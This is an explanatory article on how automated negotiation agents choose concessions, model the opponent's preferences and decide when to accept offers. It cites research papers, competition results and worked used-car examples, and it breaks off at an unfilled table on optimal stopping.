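Under relative tit-for-tat, the buyer's offer multiplied by the dealer's price stays constant, here at 80 million. If both prices keep moving, they meet near the square root of that number, at about 8,944. Against the steady dealer, the agent accepts 8,920 at *t* = 0.9, the same deal the Boulware agent gets.

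Imitation can fail when the dealer doesn't concede. If the dealer stays at 10,000, the imitator stays at 8,000, and the deadline passes without a deal even though any price between 8,800 and 9,600 would have suited both sides. Two imitators can get stuck in the same way. In the simulations, imitators followed a time-dependent rule until the opponent had made enough offers to copy. They never beat the best of the other tactics, but they ranked around third or fourth whether deadlines were short or long, while the rankings of most other tactics varied a good deal. A much later strategy called MiCRO, which makes a new concession only when the opponent does, has beaten leading agents from negotiation competitions.

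### Other resources, and mixtures

A resource-dependent tactic replaces the clock with some other quantity. One of the formulas that Faratin and colleagues give would have the car buyer offer:

offer = 8,000 + 1,600 × e^(−resource)

If the resource is the number of dealers still negotiating with the buyer, the agent offers 8,080 when there are three, 8,217 when there are two, and 8,589 when there is only one. The agent concedes because it has fewer alternatives, even if it has plenty of time left. A related tactic keeps the time-dependent formula but changes the deadline. The agent allows itself more time when more sellers are negotiating, and less when the exchanges have already gone on for a long time.

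An agent can do badly if it paces its concessions by the wrong resource. The resource-dependent agents in the simulations counted the messages the two sides had exchanged and ignored the deadline. With a short deadline, the agents that conceded more slowly were still far from their limits when time ran out.

Agents can also mix tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers they produce. Suppose the Boulware formula gives an offer of 8,050 and imitation gives 8,250. If the agent weights Boulware three times as heavily, it offers 8,100. The weights can change during the negotiation, for example by shifting gradually from Boulware to conceder as time runs out. Faratin and colleagues describe this method but tested only pure tactics, so their results don't show whether mixtures are better.

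### Working out the best offers from beliefs

A designer who picks β = 0.2 fixes how the agent will concede before knowing anything about the dealer. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues argue in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* that even the winners of early ANAC competitions made "largely unfounded choices" about how much to concede. Their method instead uses the agent's beliefs about which offers the other side would accept to calculate the sequence of offers with the highest expected utility.

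If *p* is the chance that the other side accepts an offer and *U* is the offer's utility to the agent, a sequence of three offers is worth:

p₁U₁ + (1 − p₁) × [p₂U₂ + (1 − p₂) × p₃U₃]

If the dealer accepts the agent's opening offer, the agent gets the utility of that offer. Otherwise, it makes its next offer. Baarslag and colleagues also subtract a penalty that depends on how many offers the agent plans to make. A deadline is a special case in which the penalty is zero up to the last permitted offer and infinite after it.

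Suppose the car buyer's agent believes the dealer would certainly accept 10,000 and certainly refuse 8,000, with the chance of acceptance rising evenly in between. It then gives an offer of 9,000 a 50% chance and one of 8,750 a 37.5% chance. If we ignore the other car for now, failing to reach a deal is worth zero.

The order of the offers is easy to choose, because the agent should always send the offer that is better for itself first. Offering 8,750 and then 9,000 has an expected utility of 0.391, compared with 0.367 for the reverse order. The order matters only if the dealer would accept both offers, in which case asking for the lower price first gets the agent the better deal. This holds for any two neighbouring offers, whatever their chances of acceptance, so an agent can improve any sequence that isn't in falling order of utility by swapping neighbours that are out of order.

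Choosing which offers to include is harder. With 1,600 possible deals and 25 rounds, an agent could never check every combination. The Greedy Concession Algorithm builds the set one offer at a time:

1. Find the offer that would be best if the agent could make only one. For the car, this is 9,000.
2. Keep it, and find the offer that adds the most expected utility to it. This is 8,750. An offer of 8,990 would be almost as good as 9,000 on its own, but it adds less to the pair because the two are so similar.
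3. Repeat until the agent has as many offers as the deadline allows, or until another offer would cost more than it adds. The next addition is 8,609.
4. Send the chosen offers in falling order of utility, here 8,609, 8,750 and then 9,000.

Greedy selection finds the best set of offers here, as long as the chance of accepting each offer stays fixed and each additional offer costs at least as much as the one before. In other problems, greedy methods often fail because an early choice turns out to be a mistake later. To see why they work here, imagine that the agent sends all its offers at once, the dealer marks every one it would accept, and the agent takes the best of those. With fixed chances, this gives the same expected result as sending them one by one from best to worst. The economists Hector Chade and Lones Smith proved in 2006 that greedy selection finds the best set in problems of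 this kind.

The algorithm produces a schedule much like a Boulware one without anyone choosing a β. With ten offers, the buyer's agent would open at about $8,278, raise its second offer by only $23, and make its largest increase, $250, at the end. With more rounds the agent can open lower, but its last offer is still $9,000.

Baarslag and colleagues tested the algorithm against three ANAC winners and a linear conceder in four scenarios, with 5 to 25 rounds, and repeated each negotiation 1,000 times. With 15 rounds in the largest scenario, which had 1,600 possible deals, it averaged 0.95 while the others got between 0.85 and 0.89. In the smallest, which had 27, it got 0.88 and only tied with the best of the others, since an agent can try more than half of the deals without much planning.

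The conditions strongly favoured the algorithm, because the opponent's chance of accepting each offer was fixed, the algorithm had the correct figures, and the other agents weren't built to use them. The experiment shows how much an agent could gain from accurate beliefs if it uses them well. A real agent has to estimate the chance that each offer will be accepted, and bad estimates could lead it to make the wrong offers.

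The original method can also be slow when there are many possible deals, because its running time grows with the square of their number. *Optimal time-based strategy for automated negotiation* (Mohammad, 2023) gives a faster version whose running time grows in proportion to the number of deals. For 1,600 deals and 25 rounds, the faster version takes on the order of 40,000 steps instead of 64 million. The paper also extends the method to protocols in which an agent may repeat an offer.

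### Why a better alternative justifies bolder offers

So far, the calculation has given failure a value of zero, but the car buyer can always get the other car for 9,600, which has a utility of 0.2. In 2024, Tamara Florijn, Pınar Yolum and Tim Baarslag published MIA-RVelous, a greedy algorithm that takes this reservation value into account. With one offer left, the expected utility becomes:

p × U + (1 − p) × reservation value

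A bold offer fails more often, so it benefits more from a good alternative. In the paper's example, about choosing where to have dinner, fast food is the best single proposal when failure is worth nothing. With a reservation value of 0.2, sushi becomes the best, with an expected utility of 0.34 against 0.32 and 0.29 for the other choices. (The paper's table has a misprint, with 1 − 0.1 where it should have 1 − 0.9.)

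The same thing happens with the car, using the beliefs from before:

| Last offer | Buyer's utility | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility if failure is worth 0 | Expected utility if failure is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,400 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8,800 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 8,400 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The other car, at 9,600, lowers the best final offer from 9,000 to 8,800. If that car cost 9,200, the best final offer would be 8,600. Under these beliefs, the best final offer falls by one dollar for every two-dollar drop in the other car's price.

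Earlier offers become bolder as well. This is the full plan for three offers:

| Buyer's alternative | Opening offer | Middle offer | Final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth no more than paying 10,000 | 8,609 | 8,750 | 9,000 |
| Other car at 9,600 | 8,538 | 8,640 | 8,800 |
| Other car at 9,200 | 8,445 | 8,510 | 8,600 |

Greedy selection still finds the best plan if the agent first subtracts the reservation value from the utility of every deal. The problem is then the same as before, except that each deal is scored by how much it improves on walking away. Deals worse than the alternative get negative scores and are excluded. The agent can also use this calculation to decide how long to keep negotiating. With the other car priced at 9,600 dollars, planning a third offer adds about 0.07, or 145 dollars, so it isn't worthwhile if another round costs the buyer more than that.

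The time-dependent formula uses the outside option differently. In that formula, a better alternative lowers the price the agent reaches at the deadline, and every offer after the opening falls with it. Here, the agent may never get close to its walk-away price. With the other car at 9,600, it would stop at 8,800 and accept a 60% chance of failure.

### When a refusal carries information

The greedy algorithms assume that each offer's chance of acceptance is fixed and independent of the others, so a refusal doesn't change the chance that the next offer is accepted. That can be reasonable for packages with very different terms, but it poorly describes a dealer with a single hidden floor. If such a dealer refuses 8,640, its floor must be higher than that, which lowers the chance that it will accept 8,800.

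The difference changes the shape of the schedule. Suppose the buyer's agent believes the floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 8,000 to 10,000, and that the dealer accepts any offer at or above it. With the other car at 9,600, the best three offers are then 8,400, 8,800 and 9,200, which are evenly spaced, so the best schedule is linear. If the dealer does have such a floor, this plan has an expected utility of 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the plan that treats refusals as uninformative, a difference of about 80 dollars.

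Baarslag and colleagues recommend updating the acceptance chances after each exchange and recalculating the remaining offers, which recovers some of what is lost. After a refusal, the agent would lower its estimate of the chance that 8,800 will be accepted. But it would already have made its opening offer assuming that refusals carry no information.

The assumption also fails in the other direction when a dealer softens over time. The steady dealer would refuse 8,950 at *t* = 0.2 but accept it at *t* = 0.8, so an agent that treats the early refusal as final would give up a price it could have had by asking again later.

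### Learning a schedule

An agent can also learn how to concede from practice negotiations. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agent designs in a simulated freight market. These included fixed concession schedules, programs that calculate the offer with the highest expected utility, and learned policies. Shippers, who buy transport, bargained over price with every carrier at once, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the deal to a rival.

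The basic fixed schedule opened near its target and made each concession half the size of the last, so it conceded most early on. As a seller, it ranked last of the nine strategies when supply and demand were balanced, earning an average of 46 dollars less than the route's reference price. The best learned policy, which imitated one of the expected-utility programs, earned 99 dollars more than the reference price, but its lead over the best expected-utility program wasn't statistically significant.

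When buyers used the same fixed schedule, it ranked second of the nine designs, with an average profit of 1,094 dollars, and none of the differences among the top eight were significant. When sellers were scarce, none of the differences among all nine were significant. So a consumer's agent may gain less from a sophisticated schedule than a firm's agent does, at least where buyers can compare several sellers. However, the market was a simulation with made-up prices.

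Training a policy in conditions unlike those it later faced caused the worst failures. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning to bargain with one opponent at a time, without competitors. As a seller, it found a match 62% of the time in the balanced market, but only 16% when buyers were scarce and it had to compete for them.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained another policy against rivals, and it kept finding matches in every market. But it had learned with a fixed value for the input that describes how an agent's other negotiations are going, so it never learned to hold out when those were going well. As a buyer, it made significantly less profit than all eight other designs in the balanced market. In one negotiation that the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and the seller accepted immediately. For the car buyer, that would mean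 opening at about 9,020, more than 200 dollars above the dealer's floor.

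## Choosing which package to offer when there is more than price

The concession schedule gives the next offer directly when price is the only issue. If the deal has other terms, the schedule gives only a target utility, and the agent still has to choose among the packages that reach it.

Suppose package A for the car costs 8,800 dollars, with delivery this week and no warranty, and package B costs 9,300, with a two-year warranty and delivery in a month. With weights of 0.6 for price, 0.3 for the warranty and 0.1 for delivery, the buyer scores A at 0.46 and B at 0.51. If the warranty costs the dealer 200 dollars and early delivery costs 150, the dealer nets 8,650 from A and 9,100 from B, so both sides prefer B. The dealer would refuse A anyway, because it won't take less than 8,800 after paying for extras.

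*Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) defines a trade-off as conceding on some terms while asking for more on others. The agent's own utility stays the same, but the other side's may rise. The other side can gain only if the two sides value the terms differently. For example, if the buyer would pay 1,000 dollars for a warranty that costs the dealer 200, including it creates 800 dollars of value for them to share.

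Here are four packages that each give the buyer a utility of 0.51:

| Price | Warranty | Delivery | Dealer nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | None | In a month | 8,300 |
| 8,633 | None | This week | 8,483 |
| 9,300 | Two years | In a month | 9,100 |
| 9,633 | Two years | This week | 9,283 |

The buyer has no reason to prefer one row to another, but the dealer could accept only the last two. (The last price is above 9,600, but that limit was for a car with no warranty.)

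The buyer also gains from a good choice of package. If the agents bargained over the car without extras, the dealer's lowest price would be 8,800, which gives the buyer 0.36. With both extras, the lowest price would be 9,150, which gives the buyer 0.655. An agent that finds the right package can therefore keep its demands higher for longer and still get a deal.

### Picking at random

An agent using the standard time-dependent formulas calculates its target utility and then offers a random deal close to it, according to the survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015). With the four packages above, half of such offers would have no chance of being accepted.

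Random choice does better when there are many turns. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, so the agent will eventually try most of the good packages. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a successful competition agent that draws its offers at random from a band around its target and widens the band as time passes. The randomness lets it explore and makes its strategy harder to detect. If the agent is about to propose something worse for itself than an offer it has already refused, it proposes the refused offer instead, since the other side should still accept it.

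An agent can also send several packages at once. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues use a protocol, proposed by Lai and colleagues, in which each side may send up to a fixed number of offers per turn and the other may accept any of them. The car buyer's agent could send all four packages and let the dealer's agent pick one. The buyer's agent would not need to estimate the dealer's preferences, but the dealer's agent would have to support the protocol.

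### Staying close to the other side's last offer

Faratin and colleagues choose the package that most resembles the opponent's last offer, on the reasoning that the opponent finds its own offer acceptable and may accept something similar. The agent works as follows:

1. It takes the utility of its own last offer as the target.
2. It generates packages that give it that utility.
3. It scores how similar each term is to the same term in the opponent's last offer, from 0 to 1.
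4. It weights each score by how much it thinks the opponent cares about the term, adds up the results and sends the package with the highest total.

In their example, a dealer has asked £27,000 for a green car delivered in ten weeks, and a customer has offered £21,000 for a yellow one delivered immediately. The dealer's agent generates three packages that are equally good for the dealer: a yellow car at £28,132 in five weeks, a red one at £26,568 in twelve weeks, and a violet one at £28,506 in seven weeks. The agent offers the yellow car because that package is the most similar to the customer's offer, scoring 0.839 against 0.828 for the red car and 0.751 for the violet.

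Suppose the dealer's last offer was 9,700 dollars with a two-year warranty and delivery in a month. If the buyer's agent weights the three terms equally, package B scores 0.93 for similarity to that offer, and the package with both extras scores 0.66. B is a good choice, but the dealer would net 183 dollars more from the package with both extras. The similarity score counts early delivery as a difference, however little it costs the dealer.

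Faratin and colleagues tested the method on negotiations with four terms. Their agent avoided listing every package by starting from the opponent's offer and moving towards its own target in steps. At each step, it generated random candidates and kept the one most similar to the opponent's offer. The opponent gained nothing or even lost with 5 candidates per step, but clearly gained with 100. Increasing the number to 200 made little difference.

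They also varied what the agent knew about the opponent's weights. Knowing only their order worked about as well as knowing them exactly. Using wrong weights worked worse than using equal ones, so an agent should assume the opponent weights all terms equally until it has some evidence about them.

The method takes time, however. Joint utility was highest when both agents made trade-offs and conceded only when stuck, but they needed 19 of the 20 possible rounds. A pair that conceded more readily finished in 12 rounds, with lower joint utility. These figures come from single runs, so they are only a rough guide.

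When terms interact, an agent may not be able to find all the packages at its target level. An agent designed by Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues creates new candidate packages during the negotiation by combining parts of its own offers with parts of the opponent's. It did about as well as a similarity method that could search every possible deal.

### Counting what the dealer changes

An agent can also estimate the dealer's utility function from the dealer's offers, score each package with that estimate, and send the one with the highest score. Such an estimate is called an opponent model, and two common kinds are frequency models and Bayesian models.

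Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, describe the frequency model of an agent called HardHeaded. The model assumes that the opponent rarely changes the terms it cares about most and that it offers its preferred options more often than the others.

In a simple version, each term starts with one point and gains another whenever the dealer leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next. Dividing by the total number of points gives the weights. Suppose the dealer holds its price at 10,000 and makes its cheapest concessions first:

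| Dealer's offer, all at 10,000 | What changed | Points for price, warranty, delivery | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warranty, in a month | – | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| No warranty, this week | Delivery | 2, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Two-year warranty, in a month | Warranty and delivery | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Two-year warranty, this week | Delivery | 4, 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.375, 0.125 |

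The agent also needs a score for each option. It divides the number of times the dealer has offered that option by the count for the option offered most often on that term. After four offers, the dealer has offered each warranty option and each delivery option twice, so they all score 1. For price, the agent can assume that a seller prefers more money, so 8,000 scores 0 and 10,000 scores 1.

The four packages worth 0.51 to the buyer then have estimated dealer utilities of 0.58, 0.66, 0.83 and 0.91, in the order of the earlier table. This ranking is correct, so the agent offers the car with both extras at 9,633. The estimated weights are poor approximations of the true ones, which are about 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06 given the dealer's costs, but the agent only needed to rank the packages correctly.

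Later versions compare larger groups of offers. The model used in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) estimates the weights from separate windows of the opponent's offers.

### Weighing hypotheses about the dealer

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, start from a list of possible opponents instead. Each hypothesis has two parts. One is a ranking of the terms by importance, which a formula converts into weights (for three terms, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6). The other is a shape for each term: the opponent may prefer high values, low values or some value in between. The agent begins by treating all the hypotheses as equally likely, unless it has prior knowledge, and then updates them after each offer:

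1. It predicts how good the offer should be for the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its best deal, worth 1, and gives up 0.05 per round.
2. It calculates what the offer would be worth to the opponent under each hypothesis.
3. It raises the probability of hypotheses that come close to the prediction and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule.
4. It estimates the opponent's utility for each possible counteroffer by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

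For the third step, the likelihood of an offer under a hypothesis is proportional to:

e^(−(utility under the hypothesis − predicted utility)² / 2σ²)

A small σ (sigma) means that the agent is confident in its prediction, so it learns faster but can also go wrong faster.

This example uses just two hypotheses about the dealer. Under the first, price matters most, then the warranty, then delivery. Under the second, the warranty comes before price. In both, the dealer prefers a high price, no warranty and late delivery. The first two offers in the table above are worth the same under either hypothesis, so they don't help tell the two apart. The third, at 10,000 dollars with a warranty and delivery in a month, is worth 0.67 to the dealer if price matters most and 0.50 if the warranty does. The predicted value is 0.90, which is closer to 0.67, so with σ at 0.2 the probability that price matters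 most rises from 50% to 79%.

A full list of hypotheses soon becomes unmanageable. With three possible shapes per term, three terms give 162 hypotheses and ten terms give more than 200 billion. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also describe a scalable version that learns the weight and shape of each term separately, using its current estimates for the others.

They tested the full method in a negotiation over four terms, always against a buyer that used the similarity method:

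| Dealer's method | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Concessions based only on its own utility | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Both sides did much better when the dealer took the buyer's preferences into account in some way. Switching from similarity to the Bayesian model made a smaller difference, and only the dealer gained from it.

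The opponent's messages can also be evidence of its preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends the Bayesian model by using a language model to interpret these messages. The agent might then learn more from a remark such as "we can't move on price, but we could look at the warranty" than from several offers.

### How much opponent models help

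To compare opponent models, Baarslag and colleagues took them out of competition agents and put each one into the same four time-dependent bidders. Each bidder offered the package that the model rated best for the opponent among those at the bidder's target level. The bidders faced eight opponents in seven scenarios, which ranged from 27 possible deals to 188,160. In one set of matches the agents had three minutes, and in the other the clock stopped while they were computing.

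| Opponent model | Average utility, three-minute limit | Average utility, clock stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded frequency model | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler Bayesian model | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Smith frequency model | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

With the three-minute limit, the best model, HardHeaded, added 0.0135, which would be worth about 45 dollars to the car buyer. Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences added only 0.016, so HardHeaded provided most of the possible benefit.

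Slow calculation explains some of the poor results. Agents using the Smith and scalable Bayesian models completed only about two-thirds as many rounds as the others, but both models did better than no model when calculation time didn't count against the agents. Speed matters less for a car buyer's agent, which has plenty of time to calculate between offers.

The gains varied widely around these averages, depending on the size of the scenario and the opponent. The four best models added about 0.002 in the smallest scenarios and 0.039 in the largest, because a random choice is less likely to find a good package among many. The HardHeaded model added 0.05 against Gahboninho, a tough bargainer, but almost nothing against agents that conceded quickly. It also added nothing against the HardHeaded agent, probably because that agent was already using a good model to find efficient packages.

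A used-car deal with three or four terms is at the small end of this range, which suggests a modest benefit. But these matches lasted thousands of rounds, and the car example has about ten. With so few offers, a model has much less to learn from, but random choice also has far fewer chances to find a good package. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

Competition results are harder to interpret, because agents differ in many ways at once. Baarslag and colleagues note that the top three agents of 2010 did not model the opponent's preferences. ChargingBoul, a 2022 entrant, has a frequency model but uses it mainly to decide on late concessions. If a stubborn opponent still hasn't agreed near the deadline, ChargingBoul becomes willing to return to the best offer it has received, as long as that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent.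 The estimate keeps the agent from rewarding an opponent that has held out for too much.

ChargingBoul came second with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. It also adapted to each opponent between negotiations. It repeatedly halved the list of offers from the previous negotiation to find how late the opponent had started making new ones, and then conceded about as late itself. A one-time car buyer's agent could not adapt this way, because it would have no previous negotiation to learn from. ChargingBoul ranked first in an unofficial rerun of the tournament, and again when the agents' learning mechanisms were removed. Shymanski reports no test without the frequency model, so the model's contribution to these results is unknown.

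Firms may have an advantage in estimating the other side's preferences. According to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, some methods do this from a large database of customers or by matching the opponent to a known type. A dealer could build such a database from its own sales, but a consumer's agent would need a provider that pools experience from many users.

### When a model misleads

Frequency models can fail badly when the seller bargains mainly over price. Suppose the dealer asks for 10,000, then 9,880, then 9,760, always with no warranty and delivery in a month. Because only the price changes, the simple frequency model would give price a weight of 0.14, and the warranty and delivery 0.43 each. It would also give a score of zero to the options the dealer has never offered.

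The agent would conclude that the dealer cares little about money and very much about not providing a warranty, so it would choose the bare car at 8,300 dollars. That is the worst of the four packages for the dealer and well below the dealer's floor. This dealer might not have thought to mention a warranty, and would gladly add one for a few hundred dollars more.

Bayesian models depend more on how the opponent concedes. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a roughly constant rate of concession as a fairly mild assumption, and the Bayesian method as more general than frequency models. The comparison by Baarslag and colleagues suggests that the Bayesian method is less general. Against an agent that made largely random offers, the HardHeaded frequency model added 0.039, while both Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model. Against an agent that went through every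 possible deal from its best to its worst, the scalable Bayesian model lost 0.054, or about 180 dollars on the car buyer's scale.

A dealer that waits before conceding causes a similar problem. If it repeats its opening offer for ten rounds, the predicted utility of that offer falls from 1 to 0.5. The agent then starts to favour hypotheses under which the dealer doesn't much like its own list price. A dealer's agent could also vary its offers to mislead the model.

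If the agent uses the model only to choose among packages that are equally good for the user, a wrong estimate just wastes a turn, though enough wasted turns can lead to unnecessary concessions or no deal. Hindriks and Tykhonov also suggest a way to notice when a model isn't working. If the probabilities of the hypotheses stay nearly equal, the agent has learned little from the offers. It could then switch to a Boulware schedule and wait for the other side to make an acceptable offer.

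For the car, the buyer's agent could also start with a rough estimate of what warranties cost dealers, which a Bayesian model can include in its initial probabilities. Or it could test its estimate by proposing package B early. If the dealer's agent replies with a warranty of its own at a slightly higher price, the buyer's agent learns more about the warranty than it did from the two price cuts.

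## Deciding whether to accept an incoming offer

At *t* = 0.8, the steady dealer asks 9,040 dollars for the car. Accepting would save the buyer 560 dollars compared with the other car. But the dealer has cut its price by 120 dollars at every step, and two more offers should arrive before the deadline. If the agent refuses, it could get a better offer, but it risks ending up with no deal.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, call this the acceptance dilemma. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, an agent's results depend on two numbers:

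average utility = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average utility of those deals

A demanding agent gets much better terms than one that accepts almost any offer, but it closes far fewer deals.

### Five simple rules and one car

Most agents use some version of a few standard acceptance conditions. The table shows how five of these conditions work for the car buyer when price is the only issue. The buyer's agent follows the Boulware schedule with β = 0.2, and the dealer's agent lowers its price steadily from 10,000 to 8,800.

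| Condition | Accepts an offer if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (AC-const) of 0.2 | Its utility is at least 0.2 | Accepts 9,520 at *t* = 0.4 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.65 | Its utility is at least 0.65 | Refuses 8,920 at *t* = 0.9, then pays 8,945 |
| Time limit (AC-time) of 0.5 | The time is 0.5 or later | Accepts 9,400 at *t* = 0.5 |
| AC-prev | It is at least as good as the agent's own last offer | Refuses 8,920 at *t* = 0.9, then pays 8,945 |
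| AC-next | It is at least as good as the offer the agent is about to make | Accepts 8,920 at *t* = 0.9 |

An agent that uses a time limit accepts whatever price is on offer when the limit arrives. With a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would have paid 9,760 dollars, which is more than the other car costs. An agent that uses a fixed threshold accepts any offer that meets it, regardless of the time left or how the dealer is behaving. A threshold of 0.2 is the walk-away price, so the agent takes the first offer that is any better than the other car.

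With a threshold of 0.65, the buyer's agent accepts nothing above 8,700 dollars. At *t* = 0.9 it refuses the dealer's offer of 8,920, then offers 8,945 under its own concession schedule. The dealer's agent accepts because it was about to ask for only 8,800. The buyer therefore pays 25 dollars more than the price the agent had just refused. AC-prev leads to the same mistake because it compares 8,920 with the agent's previous offer of 8,524.

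An agent has no reason to refuse a deal and then propose a worse one for itself, so its acceptance condition has to take account of its next offer. AC-next does this, and it was the most common condition among the agents that Baarslag and colleagues surveyed. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) gives the same rule, with a deadline check, for agents that buy computing services. The agent stops if the deadline has passed, accepts if the offer beats its planned counteroffer, and otherwise sends the counteroffer.

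AC-next depends on time only if the bidding strategy does, and mistakes in that strategy also affect what the agent accepts. If the agent is about to offer far too much, it will also accept far too much. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues had this problem with a freight-market agent whose offers came from a trained model. The agent estimated the value of continuing to negotiate partly from its own offer. It accepted far too early when they used the offer the model was about to make for this estimate, so they used the last offer it had sent instead.

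Many agents also add a margin to AC-next, so that they accept offers slightly worse than the one they plan to make. Baarslag and colleagues write this as:

α × utility of the incoming offer + β ≥ utility of the planned offer

This β is unrelated to the β in the concession schedule. With α at 1.02 and β at 0.04, the car buyer's agent would accept 9,000 dollars even though it was about to offer 8,900. This can be sensible because the dealer may refuse 8,900, while accepting 9,000 guarantees a deal.

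### Relaxing the rule near the deadline

AC-next fails when neither side concedes enough. Suppose the agent's bidding strategy caps its offers at 8,600 dollars. At *t* = 1 the dealer asks for 8,800, its lowest possible price. The agent refuses, because 8,800 is worse for the buyer than 8,600, and makes its own offer, which the dealer refuses. The buyer then pays 9,600 for the other car.

Baarslag and colleagues designed a set of combined conditions, AC-combi, for such cases. The agent uses AC-next until a set time close to the deadline. After that, it also accepts any offer that compares well with the other side's earlier offers. Two versions consider only offers from a recent period as long as the time remaining. At *t* = 0.9, a tenth of the time is left, so they consider the offers since *t* = 0.8. In one version the current offer must at least match the best of these, and in the other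 it must at least match their average. A third version compares it with the best offer of the whole negotiation.

If the stubborn agent switched to AC-combi at *t* = 0.9, it would accept 8,920 and save the buyer 680 dollars. But the Boulware agent would lose by switching at *t* = 0.8. The dealer's price falls at every step, so each offer is the best so far, and the agent would accept 9,040 immediately. AC-combi treats recent offers as a sample of what is still to come, so when a dealer's price is still falling, it underestimates how good the later offers will be. It suits an opponent whose offers go up and down.

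### Results with competition agents

In the first ANAC, in 2010, the top three agents all considered both time and utility when deciding whether to accept an offer. The agent that finished last did too, but a programming mistake had broken its acceptance condition.

To compare acceptance conditions separately from the rest of an agent's strategy, Baarslag and colleagues took three of the best 2010 agents and replaced each one's acceptance condition with 102 others in turn. The agents bargained with all seven of that year's entrants in four scenarios, with between 27 and 1,600 possible deals. Each session lasted three minutes, and the researchers tested each condition in 2,520 negotiations. A failed negotiation scored zero. The last column of the table shows the overall average recalculated for a user whose outside option is worth 0.2, like the car buyer's.

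| Condition | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility of a deal | Overall average | Overall average if failure is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 | 0.471 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 | 0.635 |
| Anything from *t* = 0.95 | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| AC-prev | 80% | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.720 |
| AC-next | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 | 0.721 |
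| AC-next with the best margin | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.759 |
| AC-combi from *t* = 0.99, best offer so far | 93% | 0.796 | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| AC-combi from *t* = 0.99, recent average | 98% | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.763 |
| AC-combi from *t* = 0.98, best recent offer | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

A fixed threshold of 0.55 did best on average, but the best threshold was about 0.6 in a negotiation over bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 in one over groceries. An agent meeting an unfamiliar seller would have no basis for choosing among them. A high fixed threshold can still be useful alongside another condition, because it lets the agent accept an unexpectedly good offer or one the other side made by mistake. An agent called IAMhaggler, for example, accepted anything worth at least 0.88 and otherwise used AC-next and AC-prev with small margins.

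AC-combi with the best recent offer beat every version of AC-next by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the agents' original acceptance conditions, which averaged 0.737. It did so by reaching a deal in nearly every negotiation, even though its deals were worth less on average than those under AC-next.

AC-combi's advantage over AC-next depends on what the buyer gets if the negotiation fails. AC-combi led the best version of AC-next by 0.025 when a failed negotiation scored zero, but by only 0.003, or about 6 dollars on the car buyer's scale, when the buyer had an outside option worth 0.2. A buyer with a good alternative can therefore use AC-next with a margin and lose very little.

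The experiment's design also put demanding acceptance conditions at a disadvantage. Baarslag and colleagues stopped the opponents from accepting offers so that the results would depend only on the condition they were testing. In the car example, the agent with a threshold of 0.65 got a deal because the dealer accepted its counteroffer. If the dealer had been unable to accept, as in the experiment, that negotiation could have ended without a deal.

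### Working out what continuing is worth

None of these conditions estimates what the agent would get if it refused the offer. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) does this with optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop waiting for something better. The agent accepts any offer worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing to negotiate.

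The calculation works backwards from the deadline. Suppose the buyer's agent believes each of the dealer's offers is equally likely to be anywhere from 8,000 to 10,000 dollars, whatever came before. If no more offers are coming, refusing means buying the other car, which is worth 0.2. If one more offer is coming, there are two possibilities:

- There is a 20% chance that it is worse than the other car, which leaves the buyer with 0.2.
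- There is an 80% chance that it is better. It is then worth between 0.2 and 1, or 0.6 on average.

Continuing is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.52. With two offers to come, the agent applies the same reasoning, except that it can now fall back on 0.52 instead of 0.2. In general, for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1:

value of continuing = ½ + ½ × (value of continuing with one offer fewer)²

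| Offers still to come | Value of continuing | Highest price to accept | What the steady dealer asks |
|---|---|---|---|
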